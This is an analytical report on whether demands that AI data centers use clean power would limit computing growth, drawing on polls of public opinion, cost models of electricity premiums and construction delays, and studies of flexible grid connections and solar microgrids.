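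Each firm would prefer that its rivals pay for the cleanup. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms prevent regulation in fewer cases when they act separately than when they coordinate. Google could buy clean power for every hour of the year and still face new rules because xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis.

The model works best for groups that want conditions on power and would find a long campaign expensive. A company facing such groups could use clean-power contracts to avoid stricter environmental rules without giving up any computing. People who want AI built faster have reason to welcome that result, but those who want it slowed could lose these groups as allies.

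### Demands that would still limit computing

Suppose an AI company wants to use 50 percent more electricity next year, about the rate AI-focused data centers grew in 2025. It also replaces old chips fast enough to make its whole fleet 40 percent more efficient, close to the yearly hardware trend that Epoch AI estimates. Without limits, its computing would grow to 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times the current amount. The table shows what would happen if it fully met various demands.

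| Demand | Electricity use (today = 1) | Computing (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All power clean, with ample supply | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Emissions per megawatt-hour cut in half | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| No rise in total emissions, met with clean power | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Shutdown during the 100 hours of highest demand on the grid | 1.48 | 2.08 |
| All growth from clean power, with supply for only 20 percent more | 1.2 | 1.7 |
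| No rise in total electricity use | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| No rise in computing | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A clean-power condition limits computing only while clean power is scarce. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who proposed an alliance with the climate movement was counting on that scarcity. The Georgia chapter's demand that clean energy and efficiency cover all data center growth could limit computing for some years, until developers built enough new supply. Conditions on flexibility reduce computing very little. NRDC suggests requiring data centers to shut down when demand on the grid peaks, or connecting them faster if they agree to do so, but 100 hours of shutdowns would take up only about 1 percent of the year.

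A ban on building on public land would mostly move construction elsewhere. A national moratorium would be far more restrictive while it lasted, though companies could still put better chips in existing buildings or build abroad. Once Congress adopted the rules the moratorium's supporters wanted, computing could grow again unless those rules capped electricity or computing itself.

The Green Screen Coalition comes closest to asking for a limit on computing. Besides calling for energy caps, it asks people to consider where they could cut computation that doesn't support essential services or the public interest. One of its signers is the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned about human extinction, so the proposed alliance between AI-risk and environmental campaigners already exists on a small scale. An energy cap would give both groups part of what they want, but AI would still grow.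 If both growth rates in the example continued for five years, computing would grow about 5-fold with a cap on electricity and about 41-fold without one.

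## Whether clean power changes public opinion

Environmental groups speak for a small part of the public, and the officials who approve data centers also answer to everyone else. In polls, many people who oppose a data center near home say they would accept one that runs on wind or solar power. But the questions were hypothetical, and organizations with a stake in the results paid for most of the polls. The few experiments suggest that people also care a lot about who builds the data center and what their town gets from it.

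### Polls that specify the power source

Global Strategy Group's *Data Center Survey Analysis* (2026) has the most detailed figures. The firm surveyed 1,003 registered voters in April 2026 and did extra interviews with particular groups, for a total of 2,070. Its client was Climate Power, a clean-energy advocacy group that benefits if politicians see wind and solar as the popular answer to data centers. The slides include a suggested pitch for governors and mayors.

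Voters opposed a data center in their community by 9 points. When the pollsters asked about one powered by "clean energy like wind and solar instead of fossil fuels", the same voters supported it by 31. A separate question went through individual sources:

| Power source for a local data center | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 35 | 44 | −9 |
| Clean energy like wind and solar | 58 | 27 | +31 |
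| New wind and solar instead of fossil fuels | 62 | 23 | +39 |
| New solar farms with batteries | 61 | 23 | +38 |
| New wind energy | 61 | 24 | +37 |
| New natural gas plants | 48 | 34 | +14 |
| New nuclear plants | 37 | 47 | −10 |
| Diesel and gas generators beside the data center | 31 | 49 | −18 |
| New coal plants | 31 | 52 | −21 |

Voters liked a nuclear-powered data center no better than one with no stated power source, and much less than one that runs on gas. This is awkward for technology companies, which have large nuclear contracts. But the question was about new plants, and people may feel differently about reopening an old one, as Constellation's poll in Pennsylvania suggested.

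Clean power changed opinion more among the 272 rural voters in counties that had already fought over a data center than among voters nationally. The rural voters opposed an ordinary data center by 29 points but supported a clean-powered one by 21, a shift of 50 points, compared with 40 nationally. Their margin of support for the clean-powered data center was still 10 points smaller than the national one, and about a third of them opposed it.

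Global Strategy Group also sorted voters by how they answered throughout the survey. About 26 percent supported a local data center from the start and always supported a clean-powered one. Another 19 percent did not support a data center at first but always supported a clean-powered one, and 17 percent opposed a clean-powered one every time. The remaining 38 percent fit none of these patterns. The 19 percent are the best estimate of how many people clean power reliably persuades, far fewer than the 40-point swing might suggest.

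Climate Power had commissioned a similar poll from another firm, Blue Rose Research, two months earlier. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), based on 5,428 online responses, people supported a nearby AI data center by 25 points if it ran mainly on clean energy and opposed it by 16 if it ran on fossil fuels. Conservatives supported both, the clean one by 19 points and the fossil-fueled one by 6. Blue Rose described the fossil option as "coal or natural gas", which probably made it look worse than gas alone would have.

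Data Centre Review's *Public more likely to back data centres powered by renewables* reports a YouGov poll in which 75 percent of British respondents said they would support data centers powered by renewables, 40 percent if the power was nuclear and 20 percent if it came from fossil fuels. The founder of Alpaca Communications, which sponsored the poll, urged the industry to "go green, engage locally and earn trust", and a communications firm can sell help with that. Clean Energy Wire's *Germans worried about new data centres' environmental impact, favour clean power sources* reports that 66 percent of respondents in a German survey agreed that companies should build data centers only if enough renewable capacity is added to supply them. The climate group Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned that survey.

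### What the hypothetical questions leave out

People prefer wind and solar in all of these polls, and the preference is too large and consistent for the sponsors to have invented it. But a real contract would probably change opinion less than the polls suggest.

Part of the gain in the Global Strategy Group poll did not depend on clean power. A data center supplied by new gas plants polled 23 points better than one with no stated source, perhaps because respondents assumed that a data center with new plants wouldn't compete with households for electricity. Wind and solar polled 25 points better than gas. Since gas is the most likely alternative at many sites, 25 points is a fairer measure of what clean power adds than 40 or 48.

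The same voters rated the likely effects of each kind of data center. When the power was clean, the share who expected a positive effect or none rose from 40 to 58 percent for the local environment and from 45 to 53 percent for data privacy. Clean power could explain the first increase, but it doesn't affect data privacy, so some of the improvement looks like general goodwill toward anything described as clean.

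In the Global Strategy Group poll, each person answered both versions of the question and could easily see what had changed. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers would describe a gas-powered data center to half the sample and a solar-powered one to the other half. Any difference in support beyond chance would then come from the description.

Opinions also moved within the survey. Voters at first opposed an ordinary data center by 9 points. After reading arguments for and against data centers, and then several messages in favor of clean-powered ones, they supported an ordinary data center by 12 points. A 21-point change on the same question in one sitting suggests that many voters had not thought much about the subject. Clean power might win them over, but other arguments might also change their minds.

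The questions also asked voters to imagine that the data center already ran on clean power, whereas residents at a public hearing hear a company promise it. When Global Strategy Group offered two descriptions of data centers, 44 percent chose the one in which AI companies and billionaires "will say whatever they need to get local approval", while 35 percent chose the one that described binding contracts and public oversight. Residents who picture solar panels powering the building might also feel misled by an agreement to buy power from a solar farm in another state.

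Whether clean power produces majority support also depends on how much opposition there is to begin with, and other pollsters found much more that spring. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that 65 percent of voters opposed local construction in April and about 25 percent supported it. The same 40-point swing from clean power would bring those voters to a tie.

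Clean power can even lose public support through its association with data centers. Heatmap's *Why Data Centers Are Turning People Against Renewables* describes counties and towns that have blocked both solar projects and data centers in the same moratoria.

### Messages about water and money

The Rainey Center, a policy group, blames misinformation for much of the opposition to data centers. For *Voters Are Persuadable, But They Want Accountability and Clean Energy* (2026), it told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water "similarly to how car washes recycle water" and that many reuse the same water for up to 10 years. It then asked whether knowing this changed their view. Thirty-seven percent said they were more supportive and 6 percent said less, for a net gain of 31 points, compared with 20 in March.

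The Rainey Center asked people to report their own change of mind immediately after giving them a favorable fact, and it had no control group, so these numbers do not measure a change in support. A strong opponent of data centers who now opposes them slightly less would count as "more supportive", as would a supporter who became keener. More than half of the voters reported neither an increase nor a decrease in support. Every other favorable message the group tried also produced a gain, including one about the White House pledge on electricity bills (22 points) and one about local grid upgrades (33 points), which suggests that the format encourages agreement.

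The message also doesn't mention that some data centers with closed loops still evaporate water in cooling towers. Residents who learned this later might trust the company less than before.

*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October poll that is closer to the decision legislators face. The poll found that AI companies can soften support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay for the electricity costs they cause and to reduce local environmental impacts. Because the finding covers both commitments, cleaner power alone may not explain the effect. Reducing local impacts is also different from buying solar power elsewhere.

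Support for a moratorium depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters, 57 percent preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills, while 23 percent preferred a moratorium, according to *Data Center National Polling* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned the poll, and the result supports its campaign for stronger rules on AI. When the consultancy Milltown Partners asked about a moratorium on its own, 49 percent supported it and 16 percent opposed it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Many people who support a moratorium would probably settle for rules. However, the rules in ARI's question did not mention clean power.

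In the Rainey Center's May poll, 61 percent of voters also wanted Congress to turn the White House pledge into law, while 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough.

### A German experiment with several features at once

A conjoint experiment measures how much people care about one feature of something when several features vary together. Respondents typically see two imaginary data centers side by side and choose between them:

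| Feature | Data center A | Data center B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | German company | American company |
| Electricity | New gas plant | New wind farm |
| Local electricity prices | Up 5 percent | No change |

A computer picks each feature at random, and each person judges several pairs. Across thousands of choices, the data centers with wind farms have the same mix of operators and prices as those with gas plants, apart from chance. The researchers can therefore isolate the effect of the power source:

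effect of wind = share of wind-powered options chosen − share of gas-powered options chosen

As a hypothetical example, if respondents chose 56 percent of the wind-powered data centers and 44 percent of the gas-powered ones, the effect of wind rather than gas would be 12 percentage points. If they chose 60 percent of those with German operators and 40 percent of those with American ones, the operator's nationality would matter more, at 20 points. Researchers call each of these differences an average marginal component effect.

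The method forces respondents to make trade-offs, and they have a harder time guessing what the researchers hope to find because all the features of the data centers change at once. But respondents can prefer one of two data centers without wanting either.

Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, ran a conjoint experiment in Germany and a vignette experiment, in which respondents read a short text before giving their opinion. Prompting people to think about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and computing, raised support for building more data centers only marginally. In the conjoint experiment, decarbonization and local environmental and economic effects all influenced support. Germans also strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this preference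 was large even compared with the effects of a substantial rise in electricity prices or a different energy source.

An American company in Germany could contract for clean power to cover every megawatt-hour it uses and still be less welcome than a European competitor that burned gas. Its nationality is also much harder to change than its power supply. Nationality will not matter in the same way to Americans judging American companies, but the experiment shows that who the owner is can matter more to people than where the electricity comes from.

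### Quality of life and electricity prices

Clean power might also fail to address people's main objections to data centers. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a data center, a car factory, a warehouse or a petrochemical plant in their area, and how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, which calls the survey a Harvard-MIT poll, reports that about 40 percent supported a data center and 32 percent opposed it. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for warehouses, 0.57 for car factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants.

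Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, then estimated how closely each belief was connected to support. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. About half of that gap disappeared once he accounted for the other beliefs. Axios reports that quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices, while Harvard's own account, the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), reports that it mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

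This is weaker evidence against clean power than it looks. Quality of life is a broad judgment that can include dirty air, noise and high bills, so someone worried about exhaust from gas turbines may say that life nearby will get worse. Some of pollution's effect would then appear in the statistics as an effect of quality of life, although replacing the turbines with clean power would improve both. People may also predict that a project will ruin the neighborhood because they already dislike it.

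Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers where they live. When opponents gave their own reasons, half cited the drain on resources, including water, energy and environmental impacts, while 22 percent cited quality of life and about one in five cited higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. These answers are not conclusive, because people cannot always say accurately why they oppose something. But they make it more plausible that clean power and water savings would reduce opposition.

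### Whether opponents are judging AI

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, gives an explanation that is more discouraging for a company hoping to win people over with clean power. It describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to consider one facility within 10 miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill.

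Of the four types of facility, respondents liked warehouses best and landfills least. They preferred living near a nuclear plant to living near a data center. They also rated a facility's benefits to themselves, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers ranked last for local benefits but came close to nuclear plants for national ones. Respondents judged data center developers the most willing of the four groups to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

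A third of the people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs in their written comments, always favorably. Only 15 percent of those who considered a data center did, and a fifth of them were skeptical. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (UVA National Security Institute, 2026) concludes that people who evaluate data centers "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, says in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers".

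The experiment does not establish that people object to data centers because of their link to AI. If they do, a clean-power contract would not address their objection. Random assignment shows that people like data centers less than nuclear plants, but the facilities differ in many ways besides their link to AI. The warehouse comparison was meant to help, because people associate both warehouses and data centers with big technology companies. But warehouses also bring more jobs, and respondents recognized this, so a person who knew nothing about AI could reasonably prefer the warehouse.

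The UVA National Security Institute's earlier survey of 3,200 adults, *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), also points toward physical concerns. In it, 65 percent opposed a local data center, although respondents were told that it would support AI. Opponents most often explained their view with the words "water", "resources" and "environment". When people who did not support the data center were asked how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds, the median answer was $10,000, while 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Most people who consider AI an unacceptable danger would presumably not drop their opposition for $10,000, though it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical rebate.

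Other pollsters share the University of Virginia's view. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a survey of 2,007 adults that Public First conducted with the think tank, which generally favors faster adoption of technology. Seb Wride of Public First said that opposition was "reflecting growing concern about AI in general", not just about water and energy. The Rainey Center also found some evidence for this. Sixty percent of voters backed data centers that keep email storage free, but support fell when the purpose was AI.

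The best evidence that growing concern about AI isn't driving opposition to data centers comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In its survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42 percent in the spring to 39 percent in the summer.

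Heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who had not used AI in the past month (60 percent compared with 64 percent). They were much less likely, though, to expect AI to harm the country (29 percent compared with 54 percent).

Dislike of AI may still help explain why opposition is so high, since many people already disliked AI before they had data centers to vote against. But it doesn't explain well why opposition rose so quickly in 2026. In the Global Strategy Group poll, 22 percent of voters listed AI's threat to American jobs among their top three concerns about a local data center, while 38 percent listed higher utility costs. Clean power might reassure some voters who worry about costs, but only if it keeps bills down.

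### Rising opposition in a year of pledges

Opposition to data centers grew in nearly every series of polls. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) reports that it rose from four in ten Americans to seven in ten in nine months. Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults that found a similar change in beliefs about data centers' effects.

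| Pollster and measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, oppose one nearby | About 40% (August 2025) | About 70% (May 2026) |
| Change Research, oppose local construction | 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg, oppose new ones in the area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Pew, mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (August 2026) |
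| Pew, mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | 50% (August 2026) |
| Pew, mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (January 2026) | 49% (August 2026) |

People acted on these opinions. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions on data centers between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. In November, voters rejected all 42 data center proposals on local ballots, although the headline of *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) gives the tally as 43 to 1.

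During the same year, technology companies signed the White House pledge, announced large nuclear contracts and reported record water replenishment. Opposition might have risen further without these efforts, so the national trend is not enough to judge whether they failed.

Companies also make more promises when they face more opposition. Curi describes them turning to cash and concessions after the November losses, so in that case the opposition caused the offers. Comparing years with many pledges to years with few would therefore make pledges look harmful even if each one helped a little.

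Over the same period, developers also proposed more data centers, news coverage of them grew, and electricity prices rose. Heatmap attributes much of the lost support to the price increases. Most of the new nuclear power will not arrive until 2027 or later, so residents have had little chance to see whether companies keep their promises.

Many people also never heard about the pledges. Two months after the White House signing, only 9 percent of voters in the Rainey Center's poll knew it had happened. Still, the national trend shows that any good the pledges did was too small to offset everything pushing opinion the other way.

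A better test would compare how often similar places adopted restrictions when companies did and did not offer new clean power. Miklian's inventory of 2,191 projects could support this comparison if someone added the power source and date of each clean-power promise. The dates matter because counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement. A company that signs a clean-power contract a year after the announcement may do so after the county has decided.

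## Whether clean-power demands cost AI companies money or time

A clean-power demand could slow AI by making computing more expensive or by delaying power to a new site. The added cost is usually small, because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. Delays can be much more damaging, but only some demands cause them.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI models a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It would cost about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over the years they last. The model assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that the site has a PUE of 1.14, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83.40 per megawatt-hour. Those figures imply the electricity bill:

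1,000 megawatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 million megawatt-hours

7.1 million megawatt-hours × $83.40 ≈ $590 million

Electricity is therefore about 7 percent of the yearly cost. The share depends on how long the chips last. If the owner replaces them every three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity is under 5 percent of that. If the chips last seven years, the total falls to $7 billion and electricity rises to about 8 percent.

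Young Liu, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, gives a higher estimate of $1.3 billion a year for electricity at a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. He puts hardware depreciation at six times that, according to Mujtaba in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A constant gigawatt would cost $1.3 billion a year at about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Bernstein's analysts assume in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Few large sites in cheap-power states like Texas would pay that much. Even on Liu's numbers, electricity is a seventh of the combined cost of power and depreciation.

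### A premium of $30 per megawatt-hour

Suppose clean power costs $30 per megawatt-hour more than the power a company would otherwise buy. For a site that draws a constant gigawatt, the premium comes to:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $30 ≈ $263 million a year

This premium would raise the electricity price Epoch AI assumes by more than a third but the site's yearly cost by only about 3 percent. A company with a fixed budget could afford about 3 percent less compute. The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so 3 percent is roughly a week's growth. The company would reach any given size of training run about a week late, and the delay would not grow. A premium of $100 per megawatt-hour would add about 10 percent to the site's cost and put the company about three weeks behind.

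The $30 figure is in line with one estimate for mostly solar power. North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* describes a comparison of power systems for off-grid data centers. A system that got 90 percent of its energy from solar cost $23 per megawatt-hour more than gas alone, and one that was 44 percent renewable cost about the same as gas. The last 10 percent would probably cost far more per unit, because the owner would need panels and batteries that sit idle except in long cloudy spells.

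Companies have also shown they will pay extra for power. According to TrendForce, the seven that signed the White House pledge promised to pay for new generation and grid upgrades even if they use less electricity than they forecast. They might be less willing to pay extra if AI computing became less profitable, since power would then cost more relative to their profits.

### What a delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, models the finances of a 100-megawatt American data center. Such a data center is worth about $10 billion over its life and earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity.

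| Change | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Electricity price up 50 percent | 221 |
| Electricity price doubled | 441 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Eighteen-month delay | 877 |

The model assumes that electricity costs $75 per megawatt-hour, so a $30 premium is a 40 percent increase. That premium would cost the owner about $176 million over the life of the site, almost exactly as much as a three-month delay. To avoid waiting a year, the owner should be willing to pay a premium of about $92 for as long as the site runs.

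These figures assume high rental prices for AI chips, and a delay would cost less if those prices fell. They may also understate the cost to a company that trains its own models, because it falls behind its rivals while it waits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that the trends in their model are more reliable than any single number. The ranking still seems sound, since a data center without power earns nothing from tens of billions of dollars of planned equipment.

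### How long each source takes

A data center takes time to build, so a power source delays it only if the power arrives after the building is finished. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) puts construction at 18 to 24 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

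| Source of power | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | 1 to 3 years on average in the United States, up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| On-site gas turbines | 1 to 2 years, longer for large turbines |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | About 2 years for a large site, by one estimate |
| Reactor restart | About 3 years at Crane, if it restarts in 2027 |
| Reactor uprates | About 2 to 6 years for Google's contract |
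| New reactors | 2030 at the earliest, and later for most |

The grid and gas figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who draw partly on the International Energy Agency. They find that on-site gas can get a data center running a year or more sooner than waiting for the grid. The best-known example is xAI's first data center in Memphis, which could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

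A company starting today would probably struggle to repeat this. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. Analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, quotes a wait of five to seven years and reports that small turbines are nearly sold out until 2028. On-site gas can also be unreliable. Axios reports that turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours. The site ran on diesel generators during a period of wildfire smoke, and residents complained of burning lungs.

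### Solar and battery microgrids

A microgrid is a small power system that can run without the public grid. For a data center, it might combine a solar farm with batteries for the night and gas generators for long stretches of bad weather.

In December 2024, a team that included researchers from Stripe, Anthropic and Tesla estimated that a large off-grid solar microgrid could be running in around two years. A passage reposted by the forum user Shadow@lemmy.ca breaks this down into one to two years to acquire a site and get permits, then one to two years to build. The total is two to four years, so the team's estimate is at the optimistic end of that range. The main advantage is that the builder needs panels, batteries and a wire to the data center, but doesn't have to wait in the queue for a grid connection. Small solar installations also avoid the shortage of high-voltage transformers because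 they use low-voltage ones, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

The same article describes a solar-and-battery data center that Crusoe, the company that developed OpenAI's Abilene site, got running in about four months. It was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, or down for about 40 hours, and Crusoe is expanding it from 4 computing modules to 24. The result is encouraging, but the project is small, and few places near cities have room for enough panels to supply a gigawatt.

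Researchers disagree about whether a microgrid makes financial sense for a large site. S&P Global (2026) compared a solar-and-battery system with an efficient gas plant for a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center in West Texas, one of the sunniest parts of the country, and found that gas made more financial sense. The comparison was set up in a way that favored gas, because S&P Global matched the data center's size to the output of one standard gas plant and required the solar system to supply that much power constantly.

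In *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues made a broader comparison by simulating solar with batteries, on-site gas and an ordinary grid connection, hour by hour, at 4,378 points across the continental United States. They also used the market price of renting GPUs to estimate the cost of construction delays. A microgrid that looks too expensive per megawatt-hour may still be the better choice if it starts two years before the grid connection. The simulated data center runs near full capacity all year, so an owner willing to slow some work on cloudy days could build fewer panels and batteries than the simulation requires.

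### Flexible data centers

Grid operators plan for the few hours each year when demand peaks. If a new data center would overload a power line in those hours, it may have to wait years for an upgrade, even though the line has room the rest of the time. Under a flexible connection, the data center connects before the upgrade and agrees to draw less from the grid when the line is full. It can do this by switching to batteries or generators, or by slowing its computing.

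Brancucci and colleagues tested this by modeling a 500-megawatt data center at each of six real candidate sites in one utility's territory on the PJM grid, using the utility's own transmission data. Four sites lacked enough transmission, and all six lacked enough power plants because the researchers assumed that PJM had no spare generation. They also assumed that major transmission upgrades take five to seven years and that new power plants take about five.

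Because there is a shortage of plants, the company would pay for new capacity itself. This could be a solar farm with batteries, a gas plant, or a "virtual power plant" that pays many small customers to use less at peak times. With both measures, the data center could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than through the usual process. Grid power would be available for more than 99 percent of hours, and the site would use its own resources for 40 to 70 hours a year.

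The data center would lose 0.8 percent of a year's computing if it shut down completely for 70 hours, but at least three years' worth if it waited for the upgrades. Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton professor and one of the researchers, told Energy Connects that connecting years earlier means "a lot of revenue and a lot of compute time".

The study also addresses complaints about electricity bills. It finds that each gigawatt of new data centers would add $764 million to the cost of supplying power. Flexibility would avoid $78 million of this, and the company's own capacity purchases and energy payments would cover $326 million and $329 million. Other customers would pay the remaining $31 million or so.

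Google, which has an interest in faster connections, paid for the research and reviewed it before publication. The two-year estimate also depends on finding new capacity that can start within two years, but the study assumes that a new plant takes five. The company could contract with a plant already partway through the queue, but that plant might have been built without the contract. Evolved Energy Research adds that flexibility has diminishing returns and cannot replace new power lines and plants in the long run. Once enough flexible data centers have connected, few spare hours remain.

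A flexible data center isn't necessarily clean. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supplied a constant 500 megawatts, starting three years early would add about 5.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That increase would be much smaller if the company would otherwise have built its own gas plant instead of waiting. The generators that run for 70 hours a year would add very little. MIT Climate Portal's *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) also suggests that flexibility could lower costs but raise emissions.

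According to Latitude Media, federal regulators are considering whether data centers that agree to reduce their power use should connect to the grid faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments similarly speed up reviews for data centers that use clean energy or invest in the grid. In their model, saving a little over three months would offset a $30 premium paid over the whole life of the site. Campaigners who want cleaner data centers could welcome this bargain, but supporting it would undermine any effort to slow AI.

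### Tax credits and federal obstacles

Federal policy has made new wind and solar power more expensive. The 2025 tax law ends their tax credits earlier than planned, which has pressured developers to finish projects quickly, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. To qualify, new projects generally had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or must be running by the end of 2027. Those that started in time can still qualify for several years, so the full effect on supply may not come until late in the decade.

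Works in Progress puts the credit for electricity from qualifying renewables, claimed mostly by wind farms, at $30 per megawatt-hour. Losing it could raise the price a developer needs by about the premium in the example above, or somewhat less over a 20-year contract, because the credit lasts only 10 years. AI companies can pay the increase more easily than other businesses competing for PPAs, so they could end up with a larger share of a smaller supply. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the technology sector signed around 40 percent of corporate renewable PPAs in 2025.

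The federal government has also slowed some projects. In July 2025, the Interior Department began requiring high-level review of its decisions on wind and solar projects, and that year the administration ordered developers to stop work on offshore wind farms already under construction. A solar farm on private land can avoid much of this, though it may still need a federal wetlands or wildlife permit. An AI company can pay $30 more for electricity much more easily than it can shorten a federal review. If states required new renewable supply while the federal government delayed it, the two policies together could slow AI more than either would alone.

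### Four demands of increasing strictness

The table applies both tests to a one-gigawatt site. It assumes that ordinary clean power costs up to $30 more per megawatt-hour and that round-the-clock clean power costs $30 to $100 more.

| Demand | Added yearly cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | Up to 3 percent | None |
| Hourly matching from new local supply | 3 to 10 percent | None if the supply can arrive later |
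| No on-site gas | Little or none on the grid, more with a microgrid | A year or more where the grid is slow |
| No operation until the clean supply is running | Similar to hourly matching | None to several years |

Annual matching hardly affects a company's schedule, because the company can open a data center on whatever power is available and sign solar contracts anywhere, before or after the opening.

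Hourly matching from new local supply costs more because the company has to pay for power at night. It would also run into limits sooner, since a region can add only so many plants each year. But if the rule lets a company count a contract for a plant that opens in 2030, the data center can start in 2028 and use ordinary grid power in the meantime. Microsoft, for example, isn't delaying its data centers until the Crane nuclear plant restarts.

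A ban on on-site gas might save the company money, because on-site generation usually costs more than grid power, but it would take away one of the fastest ways to start operating. Where the queue for a grid connection is seven years long, the company would have to accept a flexible connection, build a solar microgrid or go elsewhere. A strict ban would also rule out the gas backup that makes most microgrid designs affordable. Letting backup generators run for a limited number of hours would preserve most of the environmental benefit and remove much of the delay.

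The strictest demand, that a data center not operate until its clean supply is running, can delay its opening. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant connected in 2023 had waited 55 months, compared with less than 20 months in 2005. If a company began a two-year data center project and applied to connect a new solar farm on the same day, the finished building could stand idle for 31 months. If the company instead relied on a closed power plant that took three years to restart, the building would be idle for 12 months. An off-grid solar farm that opened in two years would cause no delay.

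A company would choose the fastest option the rule allowed. If existing plants counted, it could sign a contract like Amazon's with the Susquehanna plant and open its site on time. If only new plants counted, it might avoid much of the delay by opening the site in stages as each block of solar panels came online. The demand would slow AI most if it required new supply, excluded off-grid systems and applied to the whole site at once.

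### Whether power limits AI growth

A delay in getting power matters less to AI as a whole if companies have plenty of other sites, or if something other than power is limiting them. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, thinks US power supply will "probably" keep up with demand. American generation has not grown in decades, but neither has demand, and electricity prices have stayed roughly flat after inflation since the early 2000s. Data center owners can afford to pay for more power because it costs so much less than their chips.

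He expects gas turbines and solar power to supply much of the growth. He cites an estimate that data centers could free up 76 gigawatts of grid capacity by cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent at peak times. US AI data centers might need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. Training a leading model might take 10 gigawatts by then, more than the largest US power plant can produce. But companies could spread the training across several sites connected by fiber-optic cable.

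CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues instead that electricity supply is the tightest constraint on American computing. In 2025, Anthropic projected that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. AI companies know their own difficulties well, but they also want governments to speed up permits, which gives them good reason to emphasize a shortage.

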